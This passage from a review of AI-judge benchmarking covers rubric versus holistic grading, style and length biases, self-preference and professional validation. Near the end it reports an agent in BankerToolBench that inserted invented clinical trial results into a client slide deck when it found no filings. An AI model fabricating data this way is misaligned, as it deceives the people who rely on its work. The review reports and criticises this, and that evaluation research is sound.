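Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt, first with the usual order of scores and then with an average over all ten orders. The top answer changed for 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes were probably between answers of nearly equal quality, but they still matter if a developer uses the judge to select the best answer. Developers can reduce the problem by shuffling the order of the scores and averaging a few verdicts. For the judges whose agreement with humans improved, averaging over three random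 orders achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from using all ten.

### Grading with the whole rubric or one part at a time

The experiments so far don't show whether a judge should grade each criterion separately or consider them all and give one overall score. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, compared five methods with experts' scores:

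- The judge receives the full rubric and gives an overall score in one request.
- A language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The judge checks each item on an expert's list in a separate request, and software adds up the points.
- A language model breaks the rubric into a hierarchy of weighted criteria.
- Software repeatedly adjusts the judge's instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

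The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.10 on a 10-point scale is one point. The table compares the single request with the methods that divide the rubric on the biology questions, for the strongest and weakest cases among the judges.

| Task | How the rubric was divided | GPT-4.1: whole / divided | Claude 3.5 Haiku: whole / divided |
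|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | expert's list | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.263 / 0.155 |
| Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | expert's list | 0.038 / 0.086 | 0.060 / 0.081 |
| School essays | model-written criteria | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.136 / 0.180 |
| Responses to harmful requests | model-written criteria | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.133 / 0.387 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single request as the default method. Their headline result, a reduction in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker judges that also used a single request, so the improvement comes mainly from using a better model. The table compares the methods more fairly, and the single request still does better in most cases.

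This challenges the idea that smaller questions always make grading more accurate. However, the biology questions are the closest to professional benchmarks, because experts wrote a separate list of up to 22 items for each one. On these questions, checking items one at a time helped the smaller judges and made little difference to the larger ones. The essays and the responses to harmful requests are less relevant, because a model wrote the divided criteria for both. The experts had also given the essays overall scores, and Sadler argued that separate criteria may fail to reproduce such scores.

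In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from separate requests when the judge had to answer several questions anyway. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges on essays and on a dataset that tests whether models follow instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if humans and the judge rank the answers identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

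On yes/no questions about instructions, GPT-4o's tau was 0.464 when each question had its own request and 0.167 when one request contained them all. Llama's figures were almost the same. With the questions combined, the judges leaned heavily toward "yes". The difference was smaller for essays, and in a few cases a single request worked better.

GPT-4o's overall scores on the same instructions had a tau of 0.536 with humans' overall scores, higher than either method with yes/no questions. But Huynh and colleagues compared the yes/no verdicts with humans' yes/no verdicts, so these figures don't show which method measures quality better. Even so, they show that breaking a judgement into parts doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people.

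Adding context and graded examples to the rubric had mixed effects. For word choice in one set of essays, it raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.452, with separate requests, to 0.554, but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. A rubric that works well with one judge may therefore need retesting when a benchmark changes judges.

### Rubrics written by language models

Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to write them. In RAND's study, having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail hardly changed GPT-4.1's error on essays but raised it from 0.098 to 0.436 on responses to harmful requests.

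*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, Meta, 2026) measured how often a judge picked the better of two answers on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The same model wrote the rubric and judged the answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
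| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Refined with the researchers' method | 73.3% | 64.8% |

A rubric written from the question alone did worse than no rubric, and even fell below the 50% expected by chance, perhaps because generic criteria often leave two answers tied. The researchers' method starts with criteria based on sample answers, splits any criterion that more than two samples meet, and removes redundant ones. It also removes criteria on which a weak model's answer scores higher than a strong model's, which assumes that the stronger model is usually right.

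*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions for writing a rubric from the question alone. The model identifies the task, outlines what a strong answer should cover and the likely mistakes, and then writes four to seven yes/no questions. It is explicitly told not to answer the original question. The resulting criteria are likely to name topics rather than state facts, so the judge still has to know whether the answer is right. In Lin's study, judges did much worse when they had to determine correctness themselves.

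Sample answers may help partly by supplying the missing facts. GPT-4o benefited from samples that included answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Llama received samples from the same models and only returned to about its original accuracy.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long. The people who wrote the rubrics saw only the question, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the answers. Ordinary judges picked the better answer 40–47% of the time, and judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Giving judges the human rubrics raised accuracy by a further 27 percentage points.

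This result gives some support to the claim that explicit criteria can keep style out of a grade, because only the rubric changed. The test is indirect, though, because the answers in each pair differed in content as well as style, and Zhang and colleagues selected some pairs for complicated instructions or faulty reasoning instead of misleading polish. The human rubrics may have helped mainly by drawing attention to missing content.

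Zhang and colleagues think that models often miss requirements that people consider obvious. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user doesn't mention them. Using more computation on model-written rubrics had diminishing returns, so writing more criteria is unlikely to solve this by itself.

A model-written rubric can give a similar average score to a human-written one while grading individual answers quite differently. *RubricRAG* (2026) scored the same answers with both kinds of rubric and found a rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.55 between the two sets of scores. The best results came from showing the model human rubrics for similar questions. This method brought the average score within 5% of the average under human rubrics, so comparing averages alone could make the rubrics seem more interchangeable than they are.

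How consistently different judges apply a model-written rubric also depends on the subject. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. For everyday conversation, agreement between the judges (ICC) was 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's rubric. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 with either rubric. Even with human-written criteria, the judges' scores on the biomedical summaries correlated with human scores at no more than 0.30. A criterion such as "accuracy" doesn't include the medical knowledge a judge needs to apply it, whether a model or a person wrote it.

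Lin's rubrics also came from a language model, but that model copied them from exam documents and had the examiners' answers to work from. A model writing a rubric for a new legal or medical question needs another source for the facts.

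## Tests of whether style, length or authorship moves the score

The experiments described so far changed the rubric and kept the answers the same. A test of style-neutrality has to keep the rubric fixed and change the style or author of the answer. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make a grade harder to distort through cues unrelated to meaning. How much protection criteria provide depends on how strongly such cues affect a judge who has no criteria.

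### Style and length in holistic judging

Researchers noticed early that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, as *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts. In 2024, AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores models by how often their answers beat a reference answer, introduced a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length. The corrected scores agreed better with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Chatbot Arena later added a "style control" that also adjusts for formatting. Other researchers concluded that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, so it was unclear how much of the effect was bias.

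More recent tests are designed to keep the information constant. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. In other pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it prefers the other one, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

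| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can help a reader, so some preference for it may be reasonable. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The model judges also responded to content. When Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, they preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. All five models are now old, and their differences suggest that a result for one judge may not apply to its successor.

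References can also move a score. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) used answers that GPT-4 had rewritten with rich formatting or added references. When small open-weight models graded the original and rewritten answers from 1 to 10, their average score changed by 0.51 points for formatting and 0.33 for references, ignoring the direction of each change. The rewrites also sometimes added facts. One answer, which explained that the Earth's rotation causes day and night, gained a National Geographic citation and the fact that a rotation takes 24 hours, so a higher score might have been partly deserved.

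Shin and Sala also prove that agreement between judges can't show whether they are responding to quality or polish. In their simplest model, the scores from a panel of judges are:

scores = u × quality + v × polish

Here u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to quality and to polish. If quality and polish vary independently and to the same degree, swapping their labels doesn't change the distribution of scores, so a researcher couldn't tell which was which even with unlimited grades. To find out, the researcher has to change the polish while keeping the quality constant.

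### Adding criteria to a holistic judge

Soumik's study includes a limited test of whether criteria reduce a judge's preference for Markdown. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, reasoned step by step, and then chose the better one. The preference fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.76 to 0.74, and for Llama, from 0.40 to 0.35, but rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4. Step-by-step reasoning without the criteria worked better, reducing the preference to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude.

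These criteria were the same for every question and didn't list any facts for the judge to look for. The "clarity" criterion may have led the judge to reward headings. The judge could also choose an answer that scored lower on the criteria, which PRBench's formula would not allow. The result is therefore a reason for caution about generic criteria, but it doesn't test PRBench's method.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested preference judgments based on rubrics written by a language model. The researchers kept the better answer in each pair concise and made the worse one longer, with or without Markdown. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply for everyday chat and safety questions. It fell less when the model had compared alternative answers while writing the rubric, so some of the style bias probably came from the criteria themselves.

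### The same content in another style

A decisive experiment would start with answers to professional questions, such as the New Hampshire memo. An editor would rewrite each answer in a different style, and lawyers would check that both versions made the same claims and recommendations. Judges would then grade both versions, once with the expert's rubric and once holistically. If the rubric reduced the influence of style, rewriting would change the rubric scores less than the holistic ones. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for professional tasks.

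The nearest tests come from education. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay prompts. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two open-weight models grade every version from 1 to 10, using a rubric that described the levels of performance, and instructed the models to ignore grammar, writing style and informal language.

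| Average points lost by essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant loss was 0.40 points, for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen as the judge. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. This is plausible, because a judge can verify that x = 4 however casually a student writes it. But the judges gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, so the scores varied little and a bias would have been hard to detect.

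The essay results show that a written standard and an instruction to ignore style don't make an overall score style-neutral. They are weaker evidence about yes/no criteria, because the judges had to choose among ten broad levels. It is also hard to rewrite an argumentative essay in slang without weakening its arguments, and the researchers don't report having independent readers check whether the rewrites did so.

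The other test, in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), examines a scoring system that works more like a rubric. Students explain how they would handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. Language models check each answer for particular features, such as ways to resolve the conflict, and a regression trained on human grades turns these features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and scored them again.

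| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeated the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Restated the scenario, adding 77% to the length | 3.12 |
| Added a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Simplified the prose to about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Made the prose more complex, at about a 13th-grade level | 3.22 |
| Introduced random spelling errors at a rate of 30% of characters | 2.98 |
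| Paired the answer with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding answers with text from the scenario did not raise their scores, and the system handled spelling errors that would make a text almost illegible to a person. Off-topic answers lost far more points than badly written ones, although answers paired with a different question about the same skill still averaged 2.38. These results are encouraging for methods that check for specific content. An older kind of automated scorer raised essay scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale when researchers duplicated the text.

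The system was not entirely neutral. Repeating an answer lowered its score by 0.29 points, whereas a grader that only checked which features were present would have left the score unchanged. Walsh and Ivan consider the lower score appropriate because the repeated answer was less clear. Simplifying the prose lowered scores by 0.22 points, but the simplified answers were also about a fifth shorter, so they may have lost some content. The stock sentence exposed a different weakness by earning credit for mentioning a desirable attitude, much as a memorised phrase might satisfy a criterion that only checks whether something is present.

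The largest loss for informal essays was 21% of the scale's range, compared with 5.5% for the simplified answers in Walsh and Ivan's study. Grading for specific features may explain part of the difference, but Walsh and Ivan also used stronger models, from the GPT-5 series, and a different kind of question. They work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test. Neither study had judges grade the same answers holistically.

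### When the judge wrote the answer

An answer's score can also depend on which model wrote it. If a judge favours its own answers or those of related models, the benchmark will overrate those models. PRBench's judge is OpenAI's o4-mini, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models rank highest on the benchmark's hard questions. The agreement study by Akyürek and colleagues pooled answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show whether o4-mini scored GPT-5 more generously.

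Pombal and colleagues had 12 models answer questions and grade each other's answers as well as their own. For two benchmarks, a program could determine the correct verdict. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench runs tests on code. The researchers turned each instruction or test into a yes/no criterion and checked how often a judge wrongly passed an answer that failed it. They measured self-preference with a ratio:

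ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

Unrelated models are those outside the judge's family. A lenient judge can still have a ratio of 1 if it is equally lenient to all models.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
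| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 can have both a ratio of 20 on code and an accuracy of 97% because the ratio compares how often it wrongly passed failures, while accuracy covers all its verdicts. GPT-5's own programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of these failures, or 38%. It wrongly passed an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, and 38 divided by 1.9 is about 20. Those 128 errors make up just 0.2% of its nearly 70,000 verdicts, so they barely lower its accuracy.

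The effect on GPT-5's score is also much smaller than the ratio suggests. Its programs actually passed about 94% of the tests, so another 128 passes would add about 2 percentage points. The same kind of error added about 0.4 points to the average unrelated model's score. A gap of that size can change the order of models with close scores, but it would hardly make a bad model look good.

The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two differed significantly from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven wrongly passed criteria out of 32 failures. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios clearly above 1.

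A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak model's. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Both are still far above 1, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

Even this comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 favours its own work. A model that misinterprets a programming problem may write faulty code and then miss the fault when grading because it misinterprets the problem again. Another model's code could fail the same test for a reason GPT-5 can detect. The inflated benchmark score is equally wrong in either case, but the remedies differ. Hiding signs of authorship might reduce favouritism but wouldn't help a model detect errors caused by its own misinterpretation.

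Some evidence suggests that recognition matters. Nine open-weight judges had a combined ratio of 1.88 on their own code when they identified it as theirs and 0.72 when they didn't. But recognisable programs may also differ in other ways, such as length. Across all 12 judges, the ratio was 0.90 on the shortest quarter of their programs and 5.32 on the longest. A useful next experiment would be to change a program's layout and variable names without changing what it does, and see whether the judge that wrote it still overlooks the same errors.

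### Rubrics compared with other methods

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared their own answer directly with a rival's than when they graded with a rubric. This supports rubrics over pairwise comparison, but direct scoring was about as resistant to self-preference as rubric grading. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when asked about one criterion at a time than when asked about all of them at once, even though separate requests are supposed to keep a general impression from affecting the scores.

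Pombal and colleagues gave the judge the same criteria under every method. For direct scoring, they asked it what fraction of the criteria the answer met, and for pairwise comparison, which of two answers met them better. The comparison therefore shows the effect of changing the form of the verdict, but not how rubric grading compares with an overall score given without criteria.

HealthBench is closer to professional work, but no program can check whether an answer handles a patient's question well. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five large models as the reference. They measured how far each judge's score for a model differed from the reference, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9.

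Gemma 3 4B was also the least accurate judge, and it lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will tend to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, which could account for some of Gemma 3 4B's apparent self-preference. Family resemblance evidently mattered too, because Gemma 3 4B raised the scores of two larger Gemma models by 5.8 and 8.5 points but those of two weaker Llama models by less than 2.

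Llama 4 Maverick passed a smaller share of its own failures than of other models', so not every judge favoured its own output. The measurements probably understate self-preference for some models, because the reference panel included a model from every family. When Pombal and colleagues removed the OpenAI model from the panel, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

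They also estimated which kinds of HealthBench criteria increase self-preference. Negative criteria multiplied the odds of an unduly favourable verdict on the judge's own answer by a further 1.08, the emergency referrals theme by 2.2, and the communication theme by 6.5. The communication estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 38.

HealthBench classifies criteria both by theme and by the quality they measure. Pombal and colleagues report more self-preference on communication than on accuracy, but only when communication is the theme. They found no difference in self-preference between criteria that measure communication quality and those that measure accuracy. The second result matters for style-neutrality because communication quality is the category that covers how an answer is written.

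By contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference or reward for length when judges had the official answers to exam questions.

### Using a panel of judges

Pombal and colleagues tested one remedy, a majority vote among five judges from different families. On LiveCodeBench, it reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the reductions was individually statistically significant.

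A vote cancels out errors only if the judges make different ones. On tests that every model's program had failed, the correct verdict was always "fail", yet the judges agreed with each other more than chance would predict. They must therefore have tended to wrongly pass the same programs. The same problem could arise with style. If four of the five judges prefer Markdown, as in Soumik's study, a vote will preserve that preference.

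Pombal and colleagues say that including accurate judges does most to make a panel effective, but the regression they cite doesn't establish this. It predicts the self-preference of a panel's members before they vote, and the self-preference ratios were higher in panels with more accurate members. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference in individual judges either. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

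Removing criteria on which judges often disagree reduced self-preference. Identifying these criteria could help rubric writers find ambiguous wording, but removing them could also remove the criteria that require the most professional judgement. A panel of judges costs several times as much as a single judge. A benchmark maker who can't afford a panel could at least report scores from a judge outside the family of each graded model.

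### PRBench's length data

Akyürek and colleagues plotted each model's average score on PRBench against its average answer length, counting only letters and digits so that Markdown symbols would not inflate the total. GPT-oss-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models but scored lower. In finance, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers.

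Because each point is a different model with different knowledge, such a plot can hide a bias toward length. Suppose one model's one-page answers deserve 0.50 and another's three-page answers deserve 0.40. If the judge adds 0.05 for every extra page, both models will score 0.50, and the plot will show no relationship between length and score. Conversely, a rising line could appear without any bias if better models write longer answers because they cover more of what the experts wanted.

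A regression can do somewhat better. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose predicting each score from several factors at once:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × model + b₃ × length

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ each estimate the effect of one factor with the others held constant. If people and a judge graded the same answers, researchers could add a term that measures whether length raises the judge's scores more than the people's. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate their method only on simulated data. Their method would miss any bias that people share with the judge, and length could still be a proxy for content that the regression doesn't measure.

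### Adjusting scores for length

Some medical benchmarks, such as HealthBench Professional, adjust scores for length instead of trying to find out why longer answers score higher. *Provider Education* (2026), a set of slides by a physician, reports that changing a model's verbosity setting from low to medium on that benchmark added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points out of 100. The benchmark deducts 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, or about 3.8 points for the added text, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

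The length penalty can be substantial. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, that model's answers on HealthBench Professional averaged about 4,400 characters and lost roughly 7 points, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged about 3,100 and lost roughly 3. The penalty's effect also depends on the order of calculation. *InclusionMed* (2026), another medical evaluation, applies the penalty to each grade before averaging and, like PRBench, raises negative scores to zero only in the final result, so a long, bad answer can score below zero and lower a model's average.

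*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) refines the method by calculating its own length penalty from tests that prompted two models to answer the same cases at three levels of verbosity. It sets the neutral length at the median for ten models, which was 1,151 characters for standardized cases, rather than HealthBench Professional's 2,000. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is.

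*MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, objects to the benchmark's length penalty because short answers often leave out things patients need. The system's average rubric score was 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those of 2,000–3,000 and 0.71 for those of 4,000–5,000. If these are scores before the deduction, the penalty would lower the 2,000–3,000 group to about 0.67 and the 4,000–5,000 group to about 0.64, putting the shorter of the two slightly ahead. The comparison has the same weakness as PRBench's plot, since the short answers may have been to different questions.

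A length penalty also makes the score depend on style by design. MDIA's developers told their system to cut filler while keeping doses, warning signs and possible diagnoses, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. If the cuts removed nothing the rubric rewarded, the smaller penalty alone would raise the score by 4.7 points. A style-neutral score would not have changed, though the increase may be a fair reward for saving a doctor's time.

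## Comparisons of rubric scores with professionals' overall judgement

Even a style-neutral score is of little use unless it rises with the quality of the work. Medical educators have long tested checklists by comparing them with examiners' global ratings, and a few researchers have done something similar with rubrics for AI-written work in banking and law. Their results conflict. Bankers mostly preferred the work that scored higher on a rubric, but lawyers' rubric scores barely distinguished answers that lawyers could rank by comparing them with each other.

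### Investment bankers and a rubric of 150 criteria

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger or preparing slides for a client. The tasks took bankers five hours on average, and up to 21. The company Handshake AI recruited 172 bankers to create the tasks and their rubrics. Each rubric has an average of 150 criteria, worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points depending on whether the bankers considered them nice to have, minor, major or critical. The score is the percentage of the available points that the work earns.

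The judge is an AI agent that can open a workbook, inspect its formulas and run code. To test it, two bankers graded 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements to produce a consensus.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two bankers with each other | 84.6% | 0.69 |
| One banker with the consensus | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| The other banker with the consensus | 85.8% | 0.72 |
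| The judge with the consensus | 88.2% | 0.76 |

Lau and colleagues point out that the judge's 88.2% agreement with the consensus is higher than the bankers' 84.6% agreement with each other. But a consensus should contain fewer mistakes than one person's verdicts, which makes it easier to match. When all three are compared with the consensus, the judge's agreement falls between the two bankers', though their verdicts helped to form it. The judge also tends to be lenient, passing 18.6% of all the criteria that the consensus failed and 39.6% of the failed criteria about following instructions.

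These figures measure how reliably the judge applies each criterion. To find out whether the total score reflects quality, the researchers showed bankers two deliverables for the same task without naming the models that produced them. The bankers chose which was better formatted, which was more accurate and which was better overall. The table shows how often they chose the model with the higher rubric score, excluding ties.

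| Models compared | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 100.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

The rubric scores of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 were usually far apart, and bankers nearly always preferred the higher-scoring model in every respect. For the more informative pair, whose scores were closer, the scores matched the bankers' views on accuracy fairly well but matched their views on formatting no better than chance.

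This is some evidence that polish doesn't dominate a rubric score. If it did, the higher-scoring model should usually have had better formatting too. But the sample is small. The percentages for the closer pair correspond to 19 of 23 decisive comparisons on accuracy and 15 of 29 on formatting, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 93% for accuracy and from 34% to 69% for formatting.

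The result also doesn't show that rubric grading is style-neutral, because the rubrics award points for presentation. Lau and colleagues attribute the weak link with formatting to the weights, since senior bankers wanted technical correctness to count most and presentation much less. The two models' strengths also offset each other, since GPT-5.4 scored highest on technical correctness and Claude Opus 4.6 on client readiness. A total that combines both scores can be unrelated to formatting even if the judge always rewards good formatting. Because the two models' deliverables differed in content as well as style, the comparison can't isolate the effect of style.

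When a rubric and a professional disagree, the professional can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked promising, but most of the key values were typed in as fixed numbers instead of formulas. If a banker changed the purchase price in such a model, nothing else would change, which makes the model useless for its purpose. When the researchers later asked the bankers about checks they might have forgotten, many admitted that they had missed this kind of fault. The question was leading, and the researchers don't report how many bankers would have changed their choice. Still, this is a good example of a written criterion catching a fault that an expert overlooked in a polished document.

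### High scores and unusable work

In the same study, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judging how close it was to something they would send to their boss. They never chose the top rating, "sendable as-is". Even GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, failed nearly half of the rubric's criteria, so the lack of top ratings doesn't by itself count against the rubric.

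Lau and colleagues say a deliverable that scores above 95 can still be unfit for a client. For example, a rubric with 150 criteria worth an average of 5 points each has a total of 750 points, so a merger model that loses 10 points for failing one critical criterion still scores 98.7 out of 100. One AI agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. A client who spotted that mistake would have little reason to trust the rest of the model, but it would lower a weighted score only slightly.

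Nagl describes a starker case from Poland, in the exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. A language model given the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Even with the criteria, the model evidently didn't treat those errors as decisive. A rule that certain errors cap the score might help, though nobody has tested whether it would have changed these results.

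Lau and colleagues looked for a score that would separate acceptable work from the rest. They counted work as acceptable if a banker thought it needed at most light edits. Deliverables that scored at least 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those that scored lower. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to accept a deliverable if the first had accepted it. The score therefore predicted a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion did.

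That is a modest standard, because if bankers accepted 15% of the deliverables that scored below 80, they would accept only about half of those above it. The researchers also chose 80 because it gave the best result on these ratings, so the threshold would probably perform worse on new ones. The bankers also often disagreed with each other. When one gave a deliverable one of the better ratings, another agreed well under half the time.

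Bankers also disagreed when writing the rubrics. Those who reviewed the same deliverable noticed very different flaws, which is partly why the rubrics grew so long. Groups struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. The researchers eventually gave them criteria drafted by a language model, templates for common task types and a target weight for each category.

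A long rubric can combine what several experts would notice separately, which is an advantage over asking one banker for an opinion. But it also means that much of the agreement between rubrics came from the templates. Different senior bankers might have chosen different targets, and a model strong on presentation might then have ranked higher.

### When presentation is part of the work

About a third of the criteria in the judge's validation sample, 466 of 1,356, concern client readiness and presentation. One requires a slide deck to use the bank's standard blue palette, and an agent failed it by using Netflix red. The choice of colour is a matter of style, but most people would agree on whether the deck meets the criterion. The judge was almost as accurate on presentation criteria (90.0%) as on technical ones (91.5%). A criterion can therefore be objective without being style-neutral, as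 long as it names a specific feature.

Whether a grade should ignore presentation depends on what the reader will do with the work. For example, a banker might ask an AI system whether an acquisition would raise the buyer's earnings per share so that she can copy the answer into her own model. She needs the right figure, and elegant prose around a wrong one would only make the mistake harder to notice. In one *BankerToolBench* task, an agent couldn't find any filings for a drug company, so it put invented clinical trial results into a slide deck, which would be more dangerous if it were well formatted.

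If she instead asks for slides for a client meeting the next morning, text that runs off the page is a defect even if every number is right, because someone will have to fix it before the meeting. Some formatting also carries information. Bankers conventionally use blue for typed-in numbers and black for formulas, so a colleague can see which cells to change. A grader who ignored the colours would miss part of what makes the spreadsheet usable.

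Ignoring style is useful when style could mislead the grader about content, but it leaves out part of the work's quality when the client is also paying for presentation. A rubric can handle both cases only if experts specify in advance which features of presentation matter, and it is much harder to write a criterion for a design that looks professional than for one that uses a blue palette.

### Benchmarks that ask for an overall judgement

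That difficulty is one reason some makers of professional benchmarks don't use rubric scores as their main measure. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare unlabelled deliverables, usually one by a model and one by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that experts consider structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. They also value win rates because they have no upper limit, since a stronger opponent can replace the human baseline once models regularly beat it. A fixed rubric eventually stops distinguishing between models that meet nearly all its criteria.

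Style visibly influenced the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals, and was particularly strong on aesthetics. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. In *BankerToolBench*, a GPT model came first even though a Claude model led on client readiness. The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so the grading method may not explain the difference. But the contrast shows that results can depend heavily on how much weight a method gives to presentation.

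GDPval also found that instructing GPT-5 to check its work for layout and correctness and to avoid wordiness raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from better formatting, because the instructions eliminated black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. A client would surely consider their removal an improvement.

Overall comparisons also have limitations. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Losses also varied in severity. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They called about 29% bad or catastrophic, and preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases.

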